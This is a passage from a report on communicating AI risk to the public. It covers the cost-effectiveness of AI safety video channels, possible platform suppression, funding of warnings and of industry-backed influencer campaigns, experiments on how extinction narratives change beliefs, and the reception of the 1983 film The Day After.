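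| Minutes watched | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (first estimate) | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| 46.4 million (his own channel) | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The last row is probably too generous. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which he could have spent earning money elsewhere. Miles's donors also did not fund Computerphile's production or supply its audience. But the method is too rough to separate channels with similar scores, since its result can change fifteenfold when a creator checks his records.

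Most of the argument was about the quality weights. Abramovitch gave Miles a high Qa after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. However, Abramovitch met about 46 of them at social events or at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and he conceded that this biased the sample towards people interested in AI safety. Trazzi added that people named Miles because he had been almost the only YouTuber on the subject for years. The answers show that Miles recruited some valuable people, but not that his average viewer is worth three times as much as a viewer of Rational Animations, whose audience got a 4.

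Trazzi had a stake in the dispute, because he was raising money for his TikTok videos and they had scored badly. Abramovitch had rated their overall quality at 0.1, while Trazzi thought 1.0 was fair. By Trazzi's count, people had watched the videos for 4.15 million minutes. At the $26,000 that Abramovitch considered their true cost, that is about 160 minutes per dollar with Trazzi's weight and 16 with Abramovitch's. Trazzi also pointed out that another podcast had posted one of his interviews on its own channel, so the same conversation had received very different scores on the two channels. That is a good objection to a difference in Qf, but the channels could still have different audiences.

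The formula also gives the hundredth minute someone watches the same weight as the first. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought the first minute mattered far more, and ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok videos came first with 217, while AI in Context had 36 and Miles had 7. Abramovitch replied by asking when anybody had last taken action because of a one-minute video. In support of longer videos, Spartz said that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times more per view for them than for short ones. But advertisers want to sell things, and someone who only wants people to have heard of a risk might reasonably prefer the short video.

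One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of how many people avoid malaria. Emails to political representatives are closer to a result than minutes are. Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, devoted a whole video to asking people to email their representatives about AI, and about 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with the same campaign group that had far more views but led to fewer emails. The emails may have come mostly from people who were already worried, and nobody knows how many representatives read them.

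Abramovitch put the yield of good channels at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, he calculated that buying YouTube adverts would yield about 8 minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average global wage to watch would yield 10. Much of the channels' lead comes from the weights used to adjust for quality. Removing the audience weight cuts the first estimate for Miles from nearly 50 times the adverts' yield to four times.

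Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* has since used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for a paid three-month programme for 20 new creators. Past averages are a poor guide to what those 20 will achieve. Abramovitch measured channels that had survived long enough to become known, and he acknowledged that he was measuring average results rather than what an extra dollar would buy. Most new channels fail, and 80,000 Hours' prediction of the audience for its own video was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

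80,000 Hours estimates that an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. It says it has no good data on who watches or whether watching changes what people do.

### Do platforms hide videos about AI risk?

Creators have some reason to suspect that platforms limit the reach of videos about AI risk, because the companies that own the biggest platforms also build AI. Google owns YouTube and Google DeepMind, Meta owns Instagram, and Musk merged X with xAI in 2025. This conflict of interest isn't evidence that any of these companies has suppressed the videos.

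The public complaints are fairly mild. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours report noted that many YouTubers bleep words such as "kill" and "suicide" because they think the software penalises them, and asked whether this had hurt the MechaHitler video. A member of the team called the evidence "mixed". The video hadn't appeared on a YouTube leaderboard for videos that viewers vote to promote, although it had enough votes. But it had a lot of views and a normal ratio of comments to views, so she doubted that the software was penalising it much.

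YouTube's advertising guidelines allow it to limit or remove adverts on videos that show graphic violence or dwell on subjects such as suicide. These rules are not about AI risk, but they could affect a film about a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot. YouTube says that losing adverts, which creators call demonetisation, does not affect whether its system recommends the video. It does reduce the creator's income, so a creator who relies on adverts might avoid the subject next time, whereas a channel funded by grants can ignore the loss.

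The best-known audits of YouTube's recommendations deal with politics. Haroon and colleagues (2023) created 100,000 automated accounts, gave them left-wing or right-wing viewing histories and recorded what YouTube suggested. The suggestions tended to match each account's politics, and a small but growing share came from extreme or otherwise problematic channels. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed real people and found that those who watched extremist channels mostly subscribed to them already or arrived through links from elsewhere. Researchers outside the company can use these methods to check its recommendations, but no published audit appears to cover videos about AI risk.

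The best evidence that YouTube has not been hiding every video about AI risk is that one about human extinction passed 10 million views and one from Species got 8 million in three weeks. YouTube could still be reducing the reach of some videos, such as those that criticise Google, and a creator would struggle to distinguish that from a lack of interest among viewers.

Creators hold some of the data needed to settle whether YouTube suppresses videos about AI risk. YouTube tells them how many times it showed a video's thumbnail, what share of people clicked and how long they watched. If many channels pooled these figures, researchers could match AI-risk videos with science videos of similar length, audience and popularity. If YouTube were suppressing the AI-risk videos, it would show them less often even when people clicked on and watched them just as much. Creators could also upload nearly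 identical videos that differ only in whether they mention extinction or Google, though YouTube's rules against duplicates would complicate the test. The most direct evidence would be the recommendation system's scores and any manual restrictions. In the European Union, approved researchers can request platform data under the Digital Services Act, but only to study certain risks to society.

### Who pays for the warnings

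Most of the specialist channels depend on donors. According to Abramovitch and Chen, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Rational Animations $2.785 million, and a foundation linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave it $400,000. Rational Animations later told them that it had received and spent a total of $4,395,132, more than all the other channels in their comparison combined. Miles received roughly $300,000, not all of it for videos, from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk and related problems.

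The Future of Life Institute, which gave money to the Center for Humane Technology before *The AI Doc* came out, also supports creators directly. Commenters on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate say it funds the channel Siliconversations. The institute also awarded Suzy Shepherd a $20,000 prize for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama about television writers trying to invent a believable story about superintelligence. The film had 507,000 views when one of the commenters checked in 2025.

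In 2026 the institute moved into mass advertising. According to Sleepy, it put $8 million into adverts in important states, including an advert in which a mother describes her child's suicide to argue for regulating AI. A related campaign, Protect What's Human, used a public relations firm to recruit construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to make videos. Sleepy objects that such campaigns use ordinary people to make a planned message look spontaneous. The objection is strongest if the firm supplied the words, but a teacher who already worries about AI and accepts help with filming is still giving her own opinion.

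The suicide advert raises a different difficulty, because it is about a present harm and viewers moved by the mother's story may not know that its sponsor is best known for warning about extinction. The institute could fairly answer that it cares about both, and that rules requiring companies to test their products would help with both.

The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying organisation, which wouldn't name its funder, had offered her a large fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. She said it had already written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She refused the offer. She didn't identify who was paying, so her account isn't evidence against the Future of Life Institute or any other named group. But it does show that viewers can't assume an expert who appears frightened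 of AI on YouTube wrote her own script.

Donors can reasonably defend paying creators openly. Explaining AI research takes weeks of work, and few creators can live on advertising income. OutlierKit estimates that Rational Animations earns between $70 and $228 a month, too little to pay an animator for even a day or two. A grant can also leave the creator free to write whatever they like. As with the Tarbell fellowships, though, donors affect what gets made by choosing whom to fund. Under Abramovitch and Chen's Qm, a channel explicitly gets more credit for agreeing with the donor.

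### Who pays for the reassurance

The other side has more money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from AI executives and investors, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article. Its supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

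Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that in October 2025 an AI industry-backed group was preparing an offshoot, Build American AI, to run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. The group wants the federal government, not the states, to regulate AI. Its supporters argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. This is a legitimate policy argument, but federal rules might be weaker than the state laws they replaced, or might never come.

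The campaign to win over social media users had two stages, according to an investigation by Taylor Lorenz for *Wired*. Lifestyle influencers first posted about the benefits of American technology. One of them, Melissa Strahle, has 1.4 million Instagram followers. A marketing agency, SM4, then offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, quotes a sample script in which the speaker says she has "just learned" that China might get her children's data and take American jobs, and ends by declaring that she is on "Team USA".

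The agency was looking for women whose lifestyle and family videos had left-leaning audiences. This was a shrewd choice for an industry that wants fewer rules, since Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do. The scripts warned of losing a race to China instead of claiming that AI was safe. That fear leads to the opposite policy from fear of AI, because a person who is afraid of losing the race will be reluctant to slow down. The two fears can coexist, as they did in YouGov's September 2026 poll.

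The campaign group Tech Oversight accused the network of "laundering" the industry's talking points in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). The evidence does not fully support that headline. OpenAI told *Wired* that it had given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI, and Palantir also denied funding them. Brockman's support is well documented, but he can spend his own money without OpenAI's approval. Many viewers would probably see little difference between a company and its president, which may be why OpenAI has since distanced itself from the super PAC.

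A second investigation suggests that payments also went to people with right-leaning followers. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (16 November 2026), Philip Dowdell reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The report appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to be safer and more open. Most of the posts mentioned no sponsor, but one was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI. Dowdell thinks a marketing company called Urban Legend organised the campaigns.

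This report describes the payments as "likely" because the investigators mostly inferred them from patterns in the links that influencers shared. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* notes that the investigators found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was behind the posts. But Urban Legend appeared to change the system behind its links after the Midas Project contacted it, which is hard to explain if the influencers' links had nothing to do with the company.

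AI companies can also buy a programme or a platform. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business, and said its hosts would keep their editorial independence. The show's audience is mostly people in the industry, so its effect on the general public is probably small. Musk's merger of X with xAI matters more, because it gave an AI company control of the recommendation system on a site where politicians and journalists follow the news. There is no public proof that xAI has used that system to bury warnings about AI, and Musk has often made such warnings on X himself.

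### What viewers have a right to know

American disclosure rules are clearer for paid product endorsements than for paid political messages. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, expects influencers to say clearly when a company has paid them to recommend a product. A video that praises American AI in general doesn't recommend a particular product, so it may fall outside those rules. Election law requires disclaimers on many paid political adverts, but it doesn't clearly cover a paid influencer who posts on her own account and names no candidate.

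Donors can also stay hidden behind an organisation. A super PAC has to publish the names of its donors, but a non-profit such as Build American AI generally doesn't, so even a label that names the group may not tell viewers whose money paid for the post. YouTube and Instagram have their own rules requiring creators to label paid promotions, and TikTok bans paid political content, including paid posts by influencers. These rules depend heavily on creators to report themselves, since a platform can't see an agency's bank transfer to a creator.

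The same disclosure standard should apply to both sides. A viewer would want to know that Build American AI paid for a video about China, and that a donor worried about extinction paid for one about rogue AI. A regular grant is less suspicious than a fee for reading a script, but it could still influence what a creator says. A line in the video's description would be enough to disclose it.

Strahle's post of 1 April 2026 was labelled as an advert, but the label did not name who had paid for it, according to *Wired*. When The Insider looked later, someone had added a line saying she was proud to work with Build American AI, but most of her followers had probably already scrolled past the post.

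## What exposure does to people's beliefs

Donors on both sides of the argument over AI pay for videos because they expect them to change viewers' minds. Experiments give some support for this. People usually rate the danger somewhat higher after reading an article or watching a clip about AI catastrophe. But researchers nearly always ask within minutes and rarely ask again later.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

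The largest test addresses the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias, five about AI's benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so they differed in topic but little in style.

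Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The extinction headlines raised the rating for existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

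Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction comes from the second experiment, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and no such drop appeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few odd results were likely by chance alone. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

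This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both, though a legislator who spends a session on one AI bill may have no time for another.

### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what looks like a much bigger change. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain AI companies. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

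The jump in the median, from 40–60% to 60–80%, is partly due to the answer format. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only stay the same or move by a whole range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

These 89 were also unusual in that they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares began, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Their median estimate of the risk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question that year. This could bias the result in either direction, since people who come to such a talk may be unusually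 ready to accept its argument but may also have heard most of it already.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Kestin and Soares could have sent a random half of the audience to a talk on black holes and surveyed both halves before and after. If the black-hole half had also raised its estimates, the cause might have been an hour's reflection or the second questionnaire. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the argument from everything else that evening, including any wish to please the speaker. The answers were anonymous, which makes that wish less of a concern. Also, 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because they were unconvinced. Soares was also measuring the success of his own talk, although he and Kestin list most of these weaknesses themselves.

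### People new to the argument change most

The more useful finding from Harvard is that people who had heard less about the subject raised their estimates more. The 15 who had heard only a little raised theirs by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by an average of 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People with more and less prior knowledge started from similar estimates, so different starting points can't explain the pattern.

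*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of other distant risks, found something similar. The researchers built software that helps people write a story about what their own lives would be like after something has gone wrong. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, some participants used it to imagine waiting 14 months for a medical appointment because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In another, with 894, some imagined a cyberattack on satellites. Others read a story by an expert on the same general topic, or used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

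Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a third of one is a modest but noticeable difference.) In the experiment on science funding, the effect was 0.55 among people who knew little about the subject and 0.16 among the rest.

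Feeling close to a risk didn't always change what people wanted done about it. Support for policies to protect satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a difference because science funding divides people more than protecting satellites does. People's views on AI risk should be easier to change than their views on science funding because the topic is newer to most of them, but that may not last now that politicians have begun to argue about it.

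The one experiment that tested warnings on AI experts found no clear effect on their beliefs. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Beliefs shifted slightly towards concern, but chance could explain the shift. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

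If warnings change newcomers' beliefs most, a film about AI risk has the least effect on people who choose to watch it, since they probably know the subject already. A warning would have more effect on someone who came across it by accident, on a general podcast or between two other programmes. That person's new opinion may also be fragile, because the next argument they hear can sway them just as easily.

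### Tests of real articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, was among the first to test published warnings. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

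In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which proposed bombing rogue data centres, raised the average estimate by 11 points. Another *Time* article, by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's own director, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4 points, one of the two smallest increases.

The Observatory concluded that outlets people trust are better at raising awareness. Awareness rose in 52% of those who read an article from *The Economist* and in about 30% of those who saw one of two items from Fox News. But each group had only 50 people, and the items differed in much more than their outlet. The Fox video, for example, was about the White House's response to concerns over AI. A fair test of trust would give every group the same article under a different outlet's logo.

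The Observatory measured awareness by asking people, before and after they saw an item, to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It counted a success if someone added AI to their list or moved it up. Only about 7% had named AI beforehand, so almost everyone could have added it. In the first round, 40% of people on average added it or moved it up, but most did not, even though they had read or heard only minutes earlier that AI might wipe out humanity.

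*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 97 Americans who read what the researchers called a "Doomsday" packet between January and May 2026. The packet contained extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, because the researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a small change hard to see.

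Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The Bayes factor for views on AI's effect on society was above 147,000, so the shift was almost certainly real, but a Bayes factor doesn't give its size. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, in versions that did or didn't describe it in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks". The human terms made little or no difference to their views. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

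No published study appears to have measured how *The AI Doc* or the AI 2027 video, which has ten million views, affected viewers' beliefs. Tristan Harris hoped *The AI Doc* would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI, according to Techdirt. A researcher could test the effect of either one fairly cheaply by paying a few hundred people to watch it and a few hundred others to watch something else.

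### Company heads, real incidents and threatened jobs

A warning's effect may also depend on whom it cites. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. In late July, the script told them to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. People responded much better to this version, and those who might have dismissed the danger as fearmongering now thought it plausible.

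Most of the August participants had never heard of the attack, although it had been news for weeks. They also brought up *The Terminator*, *2001* and other films, which didn't stop them from taking the incident seriously. (The script had itself compared AI risk to Hollywood, so they had some encouragement.)

Engagious didn't assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the improvement could have come from those other changes or from a more receptive set of people. Its summary also gives no figures. It is still plausible that an incident persuades people more than Altman's warning does, because listeners can judge an incident for themselves but have to take his warning on trust. An experimenter could test this by giving each script to a random half of a large sample.

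In the July round, participants supported six proposed rules, such as a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants regulation might conclude that extinction isn't worth bringing up. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They take the existential danger seriously but think campaigners will mobilise more people by talking about jobs and children.

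The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children also did well, while existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

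This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. It also doesn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. A message about jobs may rank first because people already agree with it, in which case they learn nothing new from it. They could learn more from a lower-ranked message about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did change what readers thought AI could do.

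In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw the threat to them as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A campaign about jobs might therefore persuade people to take a course in AI rather than write to Congress. Children may be a better subject in this respect, since parents can't protect them from a dangerous chatbot by retraining.

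### Whether fear makes people turn away

Trippenbach and colleagues also think that warnings of extinction put people off. They rely on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. But in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by the Observatory, people who read about extinction rated the risk higher. If people usually responded to AI warnings as the theory predicts, those ratings should have stayed the same or fallen.

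*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a study that Johanna conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford, comparing a frightening tone with a hopeful one. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but one focused on the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

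The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". But readers found the frightening article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and that belief seems to have mattered more than feeling hopeful. Support for a six-month pause in AI development rose most after the frightening article. Each tone was represented by only one article, so some other feature of the writing could have caused any of these differences.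 Johanna also acknowledges testing too many things and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

Studies of health and safety campaigns support the same broad conclusion. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined many experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to change attitudes or behaviour by frightening people. On average the appeals had a modest effect in the intended direction, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the appeals reliably backfired. They worked better when they also told people something effective they could do. A 2000 meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that people reacted most defensively to messages that frightened them badly but gave them little reason to think they could protect themselves.

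Warnings about AI can easily frighten people without giving them a way to reduce the danger. A smoker who sees a frightening advert can stop smoking and cut his own risk, but nobody can make himself safer from a rogue AI system by changing his habits. The best action a campaigner can suggest is usually political, such as emailing a representative. That is quick and specific, but the sender has to believe that the representative will read the email and that a law would help. Explaining how regulation could work may therefore do more to make people act than describing again how AI might kill everyone.

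None of these studies can rule out that fear stops some people from ever starting to watch. Participants in an experiment are paid to read to the end, but at home, a person who finds the subject upsetting can watch something else. Millions of people have clicked on videos about AI takeovers, which suggests that alarming titles attract more people than they repel. However, those clicks come from people who like such videos, and creators have no record of how the people who scrolled past felt.

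### Paid readers and obliging answers

Paying people to read also exaggerates how much attention a message gets. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on questions about the articles. These experiments estimate how a warning affects people who take it in, and someone who half-watches a documentary while looking at a phone will take in less.

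Some participants may also guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly, a bias psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who reads five headlines about extinction and is then asked about extinction can easily see the study's purpose. A control group that reads nothing can't remove this bias, because only the people who saw the headlines got the hint. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave one comparison group a persuasive story on the same general topic, so that both groups could guess the purpose equally well. Tests of AI warnings could use the same design.

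It would also help to ask people about something the message never mentioned. A researcher could show them a film about AI and then, in what looks like a separate survey, ask how they would divide a government research budget. Recording whether they sign a petition or give money would be even better.

### How long the change lasts

None of the experiments on AI warnings described here has a reported follow-up with the same people weeks later. Georgiadis writes that, according to previous research, about half of such effects tend to persist. That is a reasonable guess, but the previous research wasn't about these articles and videos.

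Evidence from other subjects suggests that a single text can have a lasting effect. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read newspaper opinion pieces on political issues, and could still detect the change in their views a month later. Someone who reads an opinion piece on taxes can use its position the next time the subject comes up. Human extinction from AI comes up less often in conversation, so people may forget the argument sooner unless something in the news reminds them.

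The format of a warning may also matter. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that changes in attitude last longer when people have to think hard, ask questions or defend their view. On this theory, an hour of argument at Harvard should have a longer-lasting effect on attitudes than five headlines. Newer research has cast doubt on the theory, as the article's title indicates, and nobody has tested it on warnings about AI.

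A proper follow-up wouldn't be difficult. Researchers would show a film to one random group and an unrelated film to another, then question both groups straight away, after a month and after six months. They would need to track who dropped out, because people who have lost interest in AI are probably the least likely to answer a second survey about it.

### From one viewer to a whole country

Because the losses compound from stage to stage, a warning's effect on a population is a product of three shares:

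Share of the population changed = share reached × share of those people who change × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a warning leads 40% of viewers to name AI as a possible cause of extinction, or to rank it higher, as in the Observatory's first round, and that half of this effect lasts. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. The table applies these assumptions to the highest estimate of *The AI Doc*'s cinema audience and to a video with ten million views. For now, it treats every visit and every view as a different American adult.

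| | Cinema documentary | Online video |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 130,000 | 10 million |
| Share of adults reached | 0.05% | 3.8% |
| Share who change | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the change that lasts | 50% | 50% |
| People changed in the long run | 26,000 | 2 million |
| Share of all adults | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The video's figure is much too high, because many of its viewers live outside the United States and people watched less than a third of the AI 2027 video on average. If only 4 million of the views came from American adults and only 20% of them changed their minds, the lasting total would fall to 400,000, which is still about 15 times the film's total. Even if the film had permanently changed the mind of everyone who bought a ticket, it would have affected 130,000 people, a third of the video's total under these cautious assumptions.

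Reach matters most in this comparison because the other two factors, the share of viewers whose beliefs change and the share of that effect that lasts, can't exceed 100%. Raising both to 100% would multiply the totals in the table by at most five, while the video's audience was 77 times the film's. A large streaming audience would raise the film's total in proportion. But the other two factors can also fall to zero. The missing follow-ups matter so much because ten million views would have no lasting effect if everyone forgot the argument within a month.

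The formula leaves out viewers who tell their friends and gives a senator the same weight as anyone else, but it can still show how much exposure a national change would take. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory found that about 12% of participants named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction before being shown any material. The title of its later report, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, puts the share at twice that. Both figures come from small samples from an online panel, so the true rise could be larger or smaller. On the assumptions in the table, a rise of 12 points would require a warning to reach 60% of American adults. No film or video about AI risk is known to have reached nearly that many, so most of the increase probably came from years of news coverage and people's own experience with chatbots.

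## What films about nuclear war, nuclear power and climate did to opinion

In November 1983, a television film about nuclear war reached nearly 60% of American adults in one evening. Pollsters then found that support for a freeze on nuclear weapons had not changed.

Researchers know more about the effects of a few older films than about those of any film on AI, because they surveyed audiences before and after and, in two cases, also counted what people did. The five films below dealt with nuclear war, an accident at a nuclear power plant, climate change (two films) and gas drilling.

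### A hundred million viewers and an unchanged poll

ABC, one of the three big American networks, broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983, while the BBC was still withholding *The War Game*. The film follows farmers, doctors, students and airmen around Kansas City before and after a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. Many of them die in the blasts or of radiation sickness, and nobody on screen argues for or against nuclear weapons. About 100 million people watched, including more than half of American adults, according to Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*

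Advertisers were wary of the film. ABC offered to put most of the commercials in the first half, before the bombs fell, and kept the buyers' names secret so that conservative critics couldn't press them to withdraw. It sold every slot, but reportedly for less than the $135,000 it had wanted for 30 seconds. The argument over the film brought in tens of millions more viewers than expected.

Some officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had been telling Americans that they could survive a nuclear war. One said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call Reagan a liar. Before the broadcast, the White House complained that the film would leave people feeling hopeless and offered no way to prevent a war. After it aired, officials changed tactics and agreed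 with it. ABC interviewed George Shultz, the Secretary of State, right after the film. He said it showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, which was why the United States kept weapons to deter one.

A poll by George Washington University found no change in support for the freeze. Another poll, reported by *Time*, found that after watching, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer thought a war was likely. Shultz may have contributed to this shift, since many viewers heard his reassurance minutes after the film.

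Support for a nuclear freeze also had little room to grow. By 1982 as many as 8 in 10 Americans already favoured one, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. According to a master's thesis by Powell, the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war had also peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast.

The timing of the surveys may also have hidden part of the effect. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. The gap was so short that other news is unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. But the first group was surveyed after weeks of headlines about the film, so the "before" figures would already include any effect of the publicity, and the second group had not yet had time to argue about the film at work.

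Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought that reports of the polls had given people the wrong impression. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking about the salience of nuclear war and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent one. A poll about the freeze could miss changes in either, because someone who had always wanted a freeze would give the same answer even if she now thought about nuclear war every day and had just written to her senator.

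Some viewers did act. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, and ABC received about 1,000, mostly in support of the film. The panic that psychiatrists had predicted didn't happen, and the hotlines for distraught viewers stayed mostly quiet. Six months later, one high school student told the *New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in her first vote, partly because of the film. Another said he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then got bored.

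The groups campaigning for a freeze tried hard to turn viewers into members. One campaigner said that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The groups obtained copies of the film in advance and sent local organisers kits for viewing parties, with discussion questions and advice to invite people from churches, schools and colleges. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of anti-nuclear doctors, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the broadcast. More than 500 people came to a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, which is destroyed in the film.

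It is hard to tell how much the advertising added. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched for the cause in New York 17 months earlier without ABC's help. Overpeck concludes that the film did not inspire public action by itself and that both sides used it in an existing argument.

### What Reagan took from it

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October, before the public saw it. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed", words he also used in his memoirs.

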